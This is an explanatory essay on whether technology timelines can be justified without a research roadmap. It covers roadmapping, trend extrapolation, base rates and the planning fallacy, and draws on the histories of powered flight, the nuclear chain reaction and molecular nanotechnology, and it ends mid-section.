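# Can technology timelines be justified without a research roadmap?

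## What it takes to say how many years away a technology is

A technology timeline is a claim about when a technology will first exist, stated as a date, a range or a set of probabilities by year. Governments and companies use timelines to help decide what to fund and what to prepare for. Over the past century, people have made them for aircraft, nuclear energy, fusion power, quantum computers and human-level artificial intelligence.

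Most of these claims were about things that nobody had yet built. When a forecaster says that such a thing is twenty years away, it is fair to ask what work will take those twenty years. Some forecasters can list the tasks and how long each will take. Others have no such list and base their number on a trend curve, historical precedent, intuition or what their funders want. It is harder than it looks to judge how much to trust a number of that kind.

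### Possible, reachable, dated

Saying that a technology is twenty years away implies that it is possible, that somebody knows a route to it, and that the route takes about twenty years. People easily move from thinking a technology is possible to giving a date for it, though the two claims need quite different evidence.

Evidence that a technology is possible is often an existence proof, meaning that nature or a laboratory already does the thing, so no law of physics forbids it. In *Engines of creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) argues that molecular nanotechnology is feasible partly because living organisms contain molecular machines. Molecular nanotechnology, or atomically precise manufacturing, would make products under programmable control with each atom in a specified place. Living cells are good evidence that molecular machines can build things, but they don't show how an engineer would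 build a factory that does so.

Calculation can also show that a technology is possible. Drexler calls this exploratory engineering, and *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes his description of it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law". His example is the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed about a century ago that rockets could open the way beyond the Earth. A calculation from physical law doesn't give a year, so a forecaster who wants one must add a premise about who will do what and how long it will take.

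### What a roadmap adds

A roadmap is meant to supply that premise. It lists the steps between present ability and a stated goal, their order, and ideally a test for whether each is complete. A milestone is a checkable intermediate result that shows how far along the roadmap the work has come. Smith (2007), in *Technology roadmapping*, a report for Britain's Environment Agency, reduces the usual procedure to four questions: where are we now, where do we want to be, what is stopping us, and what would overcome the barriers? The answer to the last question is normally a list of research priorities, and a date depends on that list more than on anything else in the roadmap.

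Smith credits the American electronics company Motorola with the term. In the mid-1970s, Motorola's managers began matching expensive technology programmes to the products that would need them, and a 1987 article about their method made the practice widely known. Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping*, trace the practice further back, to aerospace. They found a 1963 NASA chart that the engineers who made it described as a coarse roadmap of space missions. It put uncrewed flights before crewed ones and showed that long stays on the Moon would depend on experience in Earth orbit. The chart had no dates, but in the accompanying lecture the engineers placed a lunar base in the latter half of the 1970s and said crewed flights to Mars or Venus would probably come after 1980.

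Nobody has built a lunar base as of December 2026. The early steps happened in the predicted order, with crews reaching orbit and then the Moon, but the funding did not last, and the last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972. The NASA date was in effect a conditional forecast, a date that holds only if some condition is met, such as a level of funding. Such dates mislead when people repeat them without the condition.

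Roadmaps are easiest to draw for the next version of something that already exists. *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a guide from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, uses a fuel-efficient car as its example. The planners set targets, such as 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005. They pick technologies that could help, such as lighter materials and better engine controls, and use the overall target to set a numerical target for each. Eighty miles per gallon might require the engine's computer to adjust its settings every so many milliseconds, which determines how fast its processor must be. Then they estimate when each candidate technology will reach its target. Because cars and engine computers already exist, the planners can measure the current value of each quantity and see how much it has to improve.

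A technology that has never been built may have no such quantities. In *Bringing the Fuzzy Front End into Focus*, also from Sandia, Beck, Boyack and colleagues write that technology planning is relatively straightforward when an organisation has a history in a field and knows where the technology is going. They use "fuzzy front end" for the situation in which the organisation lacks that knowledge.

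Still, some technologies can be roadmapped before they exist. Marblestone (2025), in *A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping*, favours roadmaps that show a seemingly impossible goal is merely very hard, in a finite number of specific ways. He worked on one for recording neural activity across a whole mouse brain. Physics limits what each recording method can do, so the planners could identify the obstacles each would have to overcome. Without that kind of theory, roadmapping is difficult. Marblestone's example is human-level play at Atari video games or the board game Go, where nobody knew in advance what a solution had to contain.

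### Five grounds for a date

A roadmap is one of five grounds on which people give dates. Another is trend extrapolation. The forecaster extends a measured curve to a chosen threshold and reads off the year. Many such forecasts rely on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, class Moore's law as a non-causal model, because a forecaster can use it without understanding what drives the curve. The weak point is usually the threshold. A forecaster can use a curve of computing speed to find the year in which a machine will match some estimate of the brain's operations per second, and still have no idea whether anyone will be able to program it.

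Another way to estimate a date is to use a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, similar things happened in a defined set of past cases. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, describes the standard method, which is to gather a sample of similar projects, work out the spread of their results, and compare the new project with that spread. Some forecasters turn a base rate into a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. These methods don't require a list of steps, but forecasters must decide which past cases count as similar, and for a technology without close precedents that decision can determine the forecast.

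Expert judgement is the most common basis for a technology timeline and often the weakest. Armstrong and Sotala cite psychological research that found experts do well at repeated tasks that break into parts and give prompt feedback. A technology first arrives only once, and the expert may have retired before the feedback comes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reaches the same conclusion about predicting when AI will arrive. In Armstrong and Sotala's own collection of 95 AI timelines, the experts' dates looked much like non-experts' dates, which supports this concern.

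The remaining ground for a date is a sponsor's target, the date by which a government or company wants the technology. British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a railway reach the west coast by 1881, but the builders drove the last spike in 1885. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tells this story and notes that the backers of great public works may deliberately give optimistic estimates to win approval. A target can also attract money that helps to meet it, as when NASA met President Kennedy's 1961 goal of landing on the Moon before the decade was out. With any official date, it helps to ask whether the people who set it expected to meet it or only hoped to.

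These grounds depend on one another. The durations in a roadmap usually come from expert judgement, so an impressive chart may be based only on guesses.

### Grind and insight

Across all five grounds, Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight applies. Grind is remaining work of a known kind that can be completed with enough labour and money, while insight requires an idea nobody yet has. They argue that people predict grind fairly well, especially managers who are not directly involved in the project. Even creative work can count as grind, since video game release dates slip but are seldom absurd.

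Armstrong and Sotala's examples of problems that require insight are two mathematical questions, the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, both unsolved when they wrote. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved, even though they have a clear statement of what must be proved. In AI, Armstrong and Sotala point out, nobody knew which insights were missing. The outlook would improve if any one of several ideas would be enough, but a forecaster would need good reasons to think so.

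Armstrong and Sotala give weight to a forecast based on grind only if its author makes a good case that no new insight is needed. They mainly criticize the argument that AI will arrive when computers reach some level of speed, which treats the whole problem as grind, often without showing that it is. They consider whole brain emulation, the plan to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer, one of the few proposals with a convincing case that no new insight is needed.

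Many roadmaps don't meet this condition. Garcia and Bray acknowledge that a difficult target may require breakthroughs in several technologies. A planner can show where in the order of work a breakthrough is needed, but has no good way to estimate how many years it will take. Engineers can also misjudge which steps need one. They may expect a step to require only hard work with known methods, then find when they reach it that no method they know will work. Other times, a problem looks hopeless until someone has the missing idea, and then solving it only requires hiring enough people.

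### From five steps to a date

Even if a roadmap has passed Armstrong and Sotala's test and every step on it is grind, turning it into a date takes some care, as an invented example shows.

The roadmap has five steps, done one after another. The planners think each step has an even chance of being finished within 4 years, so its median duration is 4 years. They assume that durations follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.6. Each step then has a 90% chance of taking between about 1.5 and 11 years. The distribution is skewed toward long durations, which suits real projects because a four-year job can run seven years late but can't finish more than four years early.

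The obvious move is to add the five medians and announce twenty years. That is too soon. Averages add up in this way and medians do not, and the long tail of late finishes pulls the average of each step above its median:

average of one step = 4 × e^(0.6² ÷ 2) ≈ 4.8 years

Five steps therefore take about 24 years on average. The median total is about 23 years, with a 90% range of about 14 to 37. The chance of finishing within the advertised twenty years is roughly one in three, even though the estimate for each step is correct.

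| Invented plan (each step: median 4 years, spread 0.6) | Median total | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps in series, delays unrelated | 23 years | 14 to 37 |
| The same, plus two steps missing from the list | 32 years | 22 to 49 |
| Five steps in series, all early or late together | 20 years | 7 to 54 |
| All five steps at the same time | 8 years | 4 to 16 |

Each step missing from the list adds about 5 years to the total on average, so an incomplete list throws the estimate off more than a moderately wrong duration does. Doing steps in parallel shortens the total. So does having rival teams attempt the same step, which Garcia and Bray recommend where the risk is high. If two teams work independently and the step is complete when the faster one finishes, the average time for that step falls from 4.8 years to 3.2.

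Delays with a common cause are easy to overlook. The basic calculation treats the steps as independent, so early and late ones partly offset each other. But a funding cut or a shortage of trained people slows every step at once. In the extreme case, where all five steps run early or late together, the median returns to 20 years but the range widens to between 7 and 54 years.

A roadmap also lets people find out early that a date is wrong. If the first two steps take eight years each, the planners learn with three steps left that their four-year medians were probably too low. If they had forecast "twenty years" without any steps, they would have had no reason to revise it until the twenty years were nearly up.

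### The planning fallacy

The calculation took the four-year medians as given. Such estimates usually come from the people who plan to do the work, and they are prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take even when similar projects have overrun. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979.

Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all in the last semester of an honours thesis course, to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit their theses. The predictions averaged 33.9 days and the theses took an average of 55.5 days, excluding four students who still hadn't finished when the records stopped two semesters later. Only 29.7% of the students finished by the date they had predicted. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly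 as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by their own worst-case date.

Students who predicted longer times tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. They were good at distinguishing long jobs from short ones, but they were bad at estimating how long a job would take.

These students were a few weeks from finishing a well-defined piece of work that was almost pure grind. The same error may not carry over to engineers planning decades ahead. If the medians in the invented roadmap were too short by the same factor of about 1.6, the median total would rise from 23 years to about 38. The bias is not limited to students, though. A later paper, *Backward planning*, cites studies that found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

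To find the cause, Buehler and colleagues had people think aloud as they made predictions. Their subjects mostly told themselves a story about how the task would go. They paid little attention to how earlier tasks had gone, and they attributed past failures to special circumstances that would not recur. In another experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers had people connect relevant past experience with the new prediction. This is a problem for roadmaps, because a detailed plan is the kind of story that draws attention away from how earlier projects went.

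The usual remedy is to use base rates. *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about the present one, provided the project is broadly similar to a class of earlier ones. A railway easily meets this condition. But for the first machine of its kind, someone has to choose the class, and two reasonable people may choose classes that give dates decades apart.

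### Three answers

One view is that no date is justified when nobody can draw up a roadmap, because nobody can break an estimate into parts and check it if there is no work behind it. Attributing the estimate to an expert does not help if experts are poor at the task. But people have to act anyway. A government that declines to guess when a technology will arrive still has to decide whether to prepare for it this year, and its decision will amount to a guess about the date.

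A more permissive answer is that forecasters can justify spreading probability over many years even when they can't justify a single date. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* takes this position on AI, arguing that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, because "there just isn't enough evidence to pin it down", and that sensible planning starts from that uncertainty. Trends and base rates can help show which dates are more likely, even without a roadmap. But the spread may become so wide that no outcome could count against it.

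The last answer is that the missing roadmap is itself evidence: if nobody can even list the steps, the technology must be far off. There is some support for this in the invented example, where every unlisted step adds years. But the answer assumes that the unknown part of the route is long, when it might be a single idea that someone has next month. Atari and Go also count against it. By Marblestone's account, a roadmap to either would have been hard to draw in advance, yet by 2016 programs had reached human level at many Atari games and beaten one of the world's best Go players.

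The three answers imply different patterns in the historical record. If a missing roadmap means a long wait, technologies that nobody could map should have taken a long time to arrive, and a few quick arrivals would refute the rule. If wide ranges of dates are justified, most technologies should have arrived within the range a careful person could have given at the time. If only a roadmap can justify a date, forecasts with one should have been clearly more accurate than those without.

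## Powered flight, the nuclear chain reaction and the record of forecasts

Two stories often come up in arguments about whether experts can predict new technologies. Wilbur Wright is supposed to have said in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903. The physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility in 1939, and he ran the first one in 1942. If the people best placed to judge were so wrong, perhaps nobody should trust a predicted date for a technology that hasn't been built.

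Both stories are roughly true, but the popular versions leave out what each man knew when he spoke, which affects how much the stories prove.

### Fifty years, a lifetime or a thousand years

By 1901 people had known for almost a century which problems a flying machine had to solve. *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter of a NASA history of aerodynamics, credits George Cayley, an English squire who built a small glider in 1804 with a fixed wing, a body and a tail. Earlier inventors had mostly tried to copy the bird whole, but Cayley treated lift, control and propulsion as separate systems that an engineer could work on one at a time. His division was the outline of a roadmap, but it did not show how long each part would take, and the first aeroplane flew 99 years later.

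Experts disagreed about which part of powered flight remained unsolved. Hiram Maxim, who built a huge steam-powered machine in the 1890s, believed he had solved everything except the engine. Wilbur Wright thought the unsolved problem was control. As proof, he cited an 8,000-pound machine, evidently Maxim's, that had lifted itself off the ground but failed because nobody could balance or steer it.

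Wilbur and his brother Orville, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, therefore worked on control first. They took gliders to the North Carolina coast in 1900 and 1901. The second glider had nearly twice the wing area of the first, but according to NASA's *1901 Bicycle Tests*, it produced a third of the lift the brothers had calculated. They twisted the wings to keep the glider level, but this sometimes made it drop on the side that should have risen. They went home in August close to giving up, and Wilbur made his prediction then.

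Accounts differ on what Wilbur Wright predicted in 1901. Accepting a medal in Paris in November 1908, he said he had told Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years", according to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*. *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur recalling a prediction that men would fly some day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. In Orville's version, given in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, Wilbur said that man would not fly within a thousand years. The first two versions are compatible, since the brothers were 34 and 30 and fifty years would have taken them into their eighties. The third sounds more like frustration than a forecast. All three are recollections, and they are better evidence that Wilbur was discouraged than of the number he gave.

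The Paris speech is also a shaky source because Wilbur joked in it that his mistake had shocked him into avoiding all prediction ever since. But in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of 1 January 1908, he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. About two years before that letter, three leading figures in French aviation had predicted that France would surpass the Wrights within three months. Their forecast was much too early, and Wilbur's was probably too late, since Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909, though how independent the French work was by then is debatable.

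A better guide to what Wilbur thought in 1901 is the lecture he gave to the Western Society of Engineers on 18 September, a few weeks after the gloomy journey home. *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), the published text, sorts the difficulties into three classes, which are wings, power, and balancing and steering. Wilbur considered the first two solved to a certain extent and said that once somebody had worked out the third, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He gave no date. Within about a month, he had apparently said both that flight was a lifetime away and that one main problem remained. The two statements are compatible if the remaining problem needs an insight, since a single insight can take a long time to arrive.

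### What the Wrights still had to find out

Wilbur's list had the right headings, but it was too generous about the wings. Designers of the time calculated lift with a formula of this kind:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × a coefficient for the wing's shape and angle

The constant k, or Smeaton's coefficient, came from eighteenth-century work on windmills, and engineers had accepted a value of 0.005 for almost 150 years. The Wrights suspected that either this number or the tables of wing coefficients published by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal were wrong. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested model wings. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that, to the brothers' surprise, Lilienthal's tables were largely correct and Smeaton's coefficient was wrong. The true value is about 0.0033, so every designer who used the old one overestimated lift by about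 50 percent. The rest of the shortfall came from the shape of the Wrights' wings, which were less slender than the ones Lilienthal had measured and had an inefficient curve.

By the end of the year, according to NASA, the brothers had the most detailed data in the world for designing aircraft wings. They still had to solve the problem of control. In 1902 they added a fixed vertical tail, which helped but sometimes sent the glider spinning into the sand. On 6 October they replaced it with a single movable rudder linked to the wing-twisting wires. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission calls the modified glider the first aircraft that a pilot could balance precisely in flight.

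Most of the remaining work was laborious. The brothers had to work out how to design a propeller, which was harder than they expected. They couldn't buy a suitable engine, so they built their own, which weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower. Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced Wilbur's lecture, had said on the evening of the lecture that petrol engines already weighed between 12½ and 15 pounds per horsepower. The first powered flights followed on 17 December 1903, fourteen months after the brothers made the rudder movable.

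The unknowns that justified Wilbur's gloom in August 1901 disappeared one after another over the next fourteen months, and he was among the very few people who knew it. A new estimate in October 1902 would surely have been much shorter. His famous remark reflects what he knew at his lowest point, before the work that made the aeroplane possible.

### Moonshine and ten per cent

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew. Physicists at the time changed nuclei by firing particles at them, but nearly all the particles missed, and the equipment used far more energy than the few hits released.

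Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London, read about the speech in the newspaper and was annoyed by it. He soon thought of a method Rutherford had not considered. The neutron, discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, then eight. About eighty doublings would reach the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

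Szilard now had a mechanism, but he didn't know which element would behave in this way, or whether any would. He patented the idea in 1934 and tried several elements over the following years, but none worked. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, that the patent no longer seemed worth maintaining. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split roughly in half, a process Frisch named fission. Szilard then quickly withdrew his letter to the Admiralty.

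Fermi's group in Rome had been bombarding uranium with neutrons since 1934. They had almost certainly split it without noticing, and mistook some of the products for new elements heavier than uranium. The reaction Szilard needed had therefore been produced in a laboratory more than four years before anyone recognized it. Nobody trying in 1935 to predict when a chain reaction would be achieved could have known this.

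Fermi's doubts date from early 1939, when he and Szilard were both in New York. According to Szilard's later recollections, which the historian Richard Rhodes retells in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and made a chain reaction possible. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

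Fermi estimated the probability that a chain reaction was possible, and he gave no year. He also spoke before anyone had done the experiment that would settle the question. In March 1939, teams in New York and Paris found that a uranium nucleus releases about two or more neutrons when it splits.

After that measurement, much of the remaining problem was engineering, although nobody could yet be sure that enough neutrons would survive in a real reactor. The neutrons had to be slowed down without being lost, which required tons of refined uranium and graphite purer than any made commercially. How soon this could be done depended heavily on money, which the American government began to supply in quantity only at the end of 1941. Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction in a pile of graphite and uranium in Chicago on 2 December 1942, at a power of about half a watt.

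Rutherford had been talking about useful power, which took longer. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened at Obninsk in the Soviet Union in 1954. His dismissal therefore seems to have held for nine years or twenty-one, depending on whether one counts to the first self-sustaining chain reaction or to Obninsk.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, built a general argument on these cases in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Yudkowsky argued that people cannot safely wait for a clear sign that AGI is near before they start working to make it safe.

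Yudkowsky claims that, historically, important technologies have very often still seemed decades away five years before they arrived. They seemed so to the public, to most scientists and sometimes to the people who were about to succeed. He argues that someone who says "fifty years" usually means that they can't see how to build the technology. This feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so the forecast carries little information about which is true. He grants that people also said flight was decades away when it really was.

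He adds that the date depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasts come from people who know much less. In 1942 a physicist outside the project might well have predicted that atomic energy was fifty years away when the pile was already running in Chicago. Forecasters also tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have. Rutherford's colleagues split atoms laboriously, by bombardment, so it was natural for them to think of atomic energy as laborious too.

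Yudkowsky writes that to know AGI is decades away, one would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to get, and people seldom know that until the puzzle is nearly complete. He doubts that anyone can confidently predict the timing of such developments more than a year or two ahead. This applies to short timelines as much as to long ones. He later made a related complaint about AI forecasts based on the computing power of the brain.

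Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, who agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. Someone who can rule out an achievement for decades should be able to rule out lesser ones for two years, so the panel's hesitation suggests that its long timelines were not based on a detailed understanding of the remaining steps.

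### How much the examples prove

The philosopher Toby Ord used the same cases in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on risks to humanity's survival. He concluded that when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, we have reason to be sceptical of the technology, but we shouldn't bet our lives on the scientists being right.

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, agreed with most of this but criticised the evidence. He pointed out that Ord's footnotes weaken the stories in the main text. Rutherford's speech provoked Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed, so the timing of Szilard's idea was not a coincidence. Historians disagree about whether the idea came the next morning, as Ord's main text says, and about how much of the problem Szilard had solved. One has suggested that Rutherford saw the possibility of a weapon and was trying to discourage people.

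Aird observed that Ord's only evidence about Wilbur Wright is a story Wilbur told about himself seven years later. Wilbur might have invented or misremembered the remark, or made it only in frustration. The other accounts make invention unlikely but support frustration. In any case, the remark was private, so it has little bearing on how far to trust experts' public forecasts.

Yudkowsky's account of the pile running while the world thought atomic energy was decades off also needs qualifying. Aird noted that the bomb project was a wartime secret, so outsiders' surprise is weak evidence about technologies developed in the open. Harry Truman, while vice-president, was not told of the project until he became president. But the British, Germans and Soviets had their own nuclear programmes, so governments were aware of the possibility.

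Aird's most damaging point is about how the examples were chosen. Suppose that experts have made ten thousand forecasts about technology and that 99% were right. A writer could still easily find four striking failures among the hundred wrong forecasts, just as he could if 99% had been wrong. Four such failures therefore show that experts are sometimes wrong, but they are almost no evidence of whether experts' forecasts are generally reliable.

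One commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting* objected that the Rutherford story is better evidence for unpredictability if his speech caused its own refutation, since he could hardly have foreseen that. Another argued that Fermi's ten per cent was beside the point because, less than four years before he ran the pile, he lacked most of the information he needed to know whether it could work.

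Daniel Kokotajlo gave the best answer to the complaint about cherry-picking, which is that a few chosen examples can be informative if they come from a small set. If there have been only about a hundred technologies as important as the aeroplane and the atomic bomb, then two complete surprises mean that at least 2% of such technologies surprised almost everyone. That may be often enough to matter to a government thinking about a dangerous technology. But 2% is only a minimum, and it is far from Yudkowsky's "very often".

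### When "fifty years" is a fair estimate

Wright and Fermi may not have been mistaken, even if they were quoted accurately. Suppose a technology needs one insight, and the chance that somebody will have it is 2% each year, a constant hazard rate. The average remaining wait is fifty years, and it stays fifty years until the insight appears, because the odds haven't changed. A forecaster who says "about fifty years" every year is correct every time, including the year before the technology arrives.

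The chance that it comes quickly is small but not negligible:

within two years: 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

within five years: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

Under these assumptions, every such technology seems decades away five years before it arrives. Yudkowsky's pattern would hold without exception, even though the forecasters had made no mistake. They would still sound foolish, which is part of the complaint that nanotechnology is always twenty years away. Fermi's estimate of ten per cent could also have been reasonable, since about one in ten events given that probability should happen.

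A technology with a 2% chance of arriving each year will take fifty years on average, but it has an 18% chance of arriving within ten. An outsider who hears only "fifty years" will not guess that, and may wrongly take it to mean "not in the next ten". Fermi's "remote possibility" also left the probability unclear until Rabi made him put a number on it.

To show that experts are badly calibrated, one would have to find that technologies they predict are fifty years away arrive within five years much more often than one time in ten. Measuring that rate requires a collection of forecasts that includes unremarkable ones, not just a list of famous surprises.

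### Larger samples

Most people who argue about long-range forecasting have not done this. Luke Muehlhauser, whom Aird quotes, complained that those who think it feasible list a few forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. Some studies are better.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright reported that a panel of judges rated fewer than half of them as good forecasts that came true in time. The judges gave that rating to about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in the underlying technology, which the forecasters could extrapolate.

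Kahn and Wiener mostly erred by expecting too much too soon, the opposite of the error in the Wright story. A broader study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Shannon Fye and colleagues, 2013), compared published forecasts with what had happened and found that events were about as likely to occur earlier than predicted as later. Of the nine attributes it examined that might explain accuracy, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

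Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts gathered from experts had the highest share of predicted events that happened at all, while quantitative methods were best on timing. So experts seem to be better at judging whether something will happen than when. This is roughly what we would expect if they understand a technology well but have no good way to estimate how long it will take.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found more encouraging results for long-term forecasts. They scored 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 and judged their overall accuracy quite high. Accuracy differed sharply between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects, such as weapons.

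These studies don't settle the dispute with Yudkowsky, because their forecasts are mostly claims that something would happen, while his examples are people saying that something wouldn't, or not for a very long time. Most of the technologies were also improvements on existing ones. But if experts in general had a strong habit of predicting technologies too late, the errors that Fye and colleagues found should have leaned that way, and they didn't.

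The studies don't clearly favour roadmaps either. Quantitative forecasting usually means trend extrapolation, which requires no list of steps. Its advantage may also come partly from the technologies it is applied to, since a technology nobody has built rarely has a measured trend. In 1901 there was an excellent trend for one part of the aeroplane, the engine. Chanute told the engineers that the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years. Anyone could have used that trend to estimate that engines would be light enough for flight at about that time, but it gave no information about progress on the wings or the rudder.

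### The Wright Flyer and the rocket belt

Once a machine works, even badly, forecasters have more evidence. Benedict Evans, in *Not even wrong*, compares the Wright Flyer with the Bell rocket belt, an early-1960s device that lifted its wearer with jets of hot gas. Both looked like expensive toys. The Flyer flew a couple of hundred metres, and the belt stayed up for 21 seconds.

Nothing in principle prevented the Flyer from getting much better. It needed more power, a stronger frame and practised pilots, and Blériot flew across the Channel less than six years later. The rocket belt, by contrast, burned almost a litre of fuel a second. Evans calculates that the wearer would have needed to carry nearly two tonnes of fuel to fly for half an hour, a problem that no refinement could fix. He insists that anyone could have done this calculation in 1962, so his argument does not rely on hindsight.

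The Chicago pile passes the same test easily. It produced only half a watt, but a chain reaction that sustains itself at that power can in principle run at any power the cooling can handle. Less than two years later, in September 1944, a reactor designed for 250 million watts started up at Hanford in Washington State.

Evans's test must be applied with care, because his calculation rules out only one way of building a rocket belt. Later engineers built jet packs with small turbines, which draw their oxygen from the air and use fuel more slowly, and these can fly for several minutes. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on gwern.net, describes the general error. Pessimists pick one route to a technology, notice that a step on it looks impossible and conclude that the technology will never come, even though only one of many routes has to work. Rutherford made this error with bombardment. For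 jet packs, however, the second route has brought only a modest improvement, and hardly anyone commutes with one.

Even when a path exists, it can make sense to wait. Evans gives the example of early pocket computers such as Apple's Newton. Moore's law implied that chips would eventually be good enough, so the sensible plan was to work on something else for twenty years. In other cases, a path leads only part of the way. Evans thought this might have happened with self-driving cars, where machine learning had brought quick progress but the last tenth of the problem looked like most of the work. Waymo has since launched commercial driverless taxi services in several American cities, so progress has gone further than he feared, though more slowly than the industry had promised.

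Parts of a technology can be demonstrated before the whole, which gives forecasters evidence while a forecast is still useful. In the autumn of 1902 the Wrights made about a thousand glides, some longer than 600 feet, in a machine they could steer. Engines light enough for a powered version were already running. A visitor to their camp who knew both facts could have given a fairly good date for powered flight, but very few people visited.

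## Molecular nanotechnology before and after its roadmap

The Wright brothers had a glider they could steer a year before they had an aeroplane. Molecular nanotechnology already has one working part, which is billions of years old and found in every living cell. Forecasters have nevertheless put the whole technology about twenty years away for most of the past three decades, and nobody has built it as of December 2026. They had no roadmap until 2007, so we can compare forecasts from before and after that year to see what difference it made.

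### What the ribosome proves

In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that machines might one day build things by moving individual atoms. Drexler, an American engineer, described a route to this technology in a 1981 paper. The Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* explains that he proposed redesigning proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the functions of cells, until they could hold reactive groups of atoms in exact positions. Drexler co-founded Foresight, a nonprofit, in 1986, the year his book *Engines of Creation* made the idea famous.

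The central device in Drexler's scheme is the assembler. In an open letter to the chemist Richard Smalley, reprinted in Drexler and Smalley's *Drexler Smalley Debate*, he defined assemblers as proposed devices that guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. Chemists usually mix molecules in a flask and let them collide at random. An assembler would instead press one molecule against another at a chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there. A factory would contain vast numbers of assemblers, which would pass their products to larger machines for assembly.

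Ribosomes already do something similar. A ribosome reads a strand of RNA, a working copy of a gene, three letters at a time. For each set of three, a carrier molecule with matching letters brings one amino acid, and the ribosome holds it against the end of a growing chain until the two join. The finished chain folds into a protein. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), the field's first roadmap, points out that the ribosome forms these bonds by putting the reacting molecules in the right place and needs no special catalysis.

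Ribosomes show that a molecular machine can follow a program and build a precise product by positioning its parts. But they work in water, are made of floppy material and produce only chains of amino acids. Drexler wanted machines that could build stiff solids quickly and cheaply, which nothing in nature does.

Ben Snodin, writing at the research group Rethink Priorities, usefully separates these claims in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022; EA stands for effective altruism). He defines "core" atomically precise manufacturing (APM) as nanoscale machinery that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. "Complex" APM adds very stiff parts, a vacuum, high speed and a series of larger machines to join the pieces. "Consequential" APM must also make a wide range of products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, with each kilogram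 of machinery producing a kilogram of goods every three days.

The ribosome proves only that core atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is possible. Snodin put the chance that complex APM is physically possible at 50%, and the chance that consequential APM is at 5 to 25%. People who say that nanotechnology is twenty years away nearly always mean consequential APM, so the ribosome proves that only the easiest part of what they are predicting is possible.

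### Always about twenty years

Drexler and his colleagues were slow to give dates. Writing for the Foresight Institute in 2018, James Lewis recalled a general reluctance to make predictions in the years after *Engines of Creation*. In the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a 1991 book, Drexler and two co-authors wrote only that well-developed nanotechnology was "many years from now".

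By 1993 Drexler was more specific, telling *Wired*, in a prediction preserved by Elon University, that trends in miniaturization pointed to remarkable results around 2015. By then, he said, devices would be the size of molecules, and switching them would take about as much energy as molecular vibrations. The prediction extrapolates a trend to the point where devices reach molecular size.

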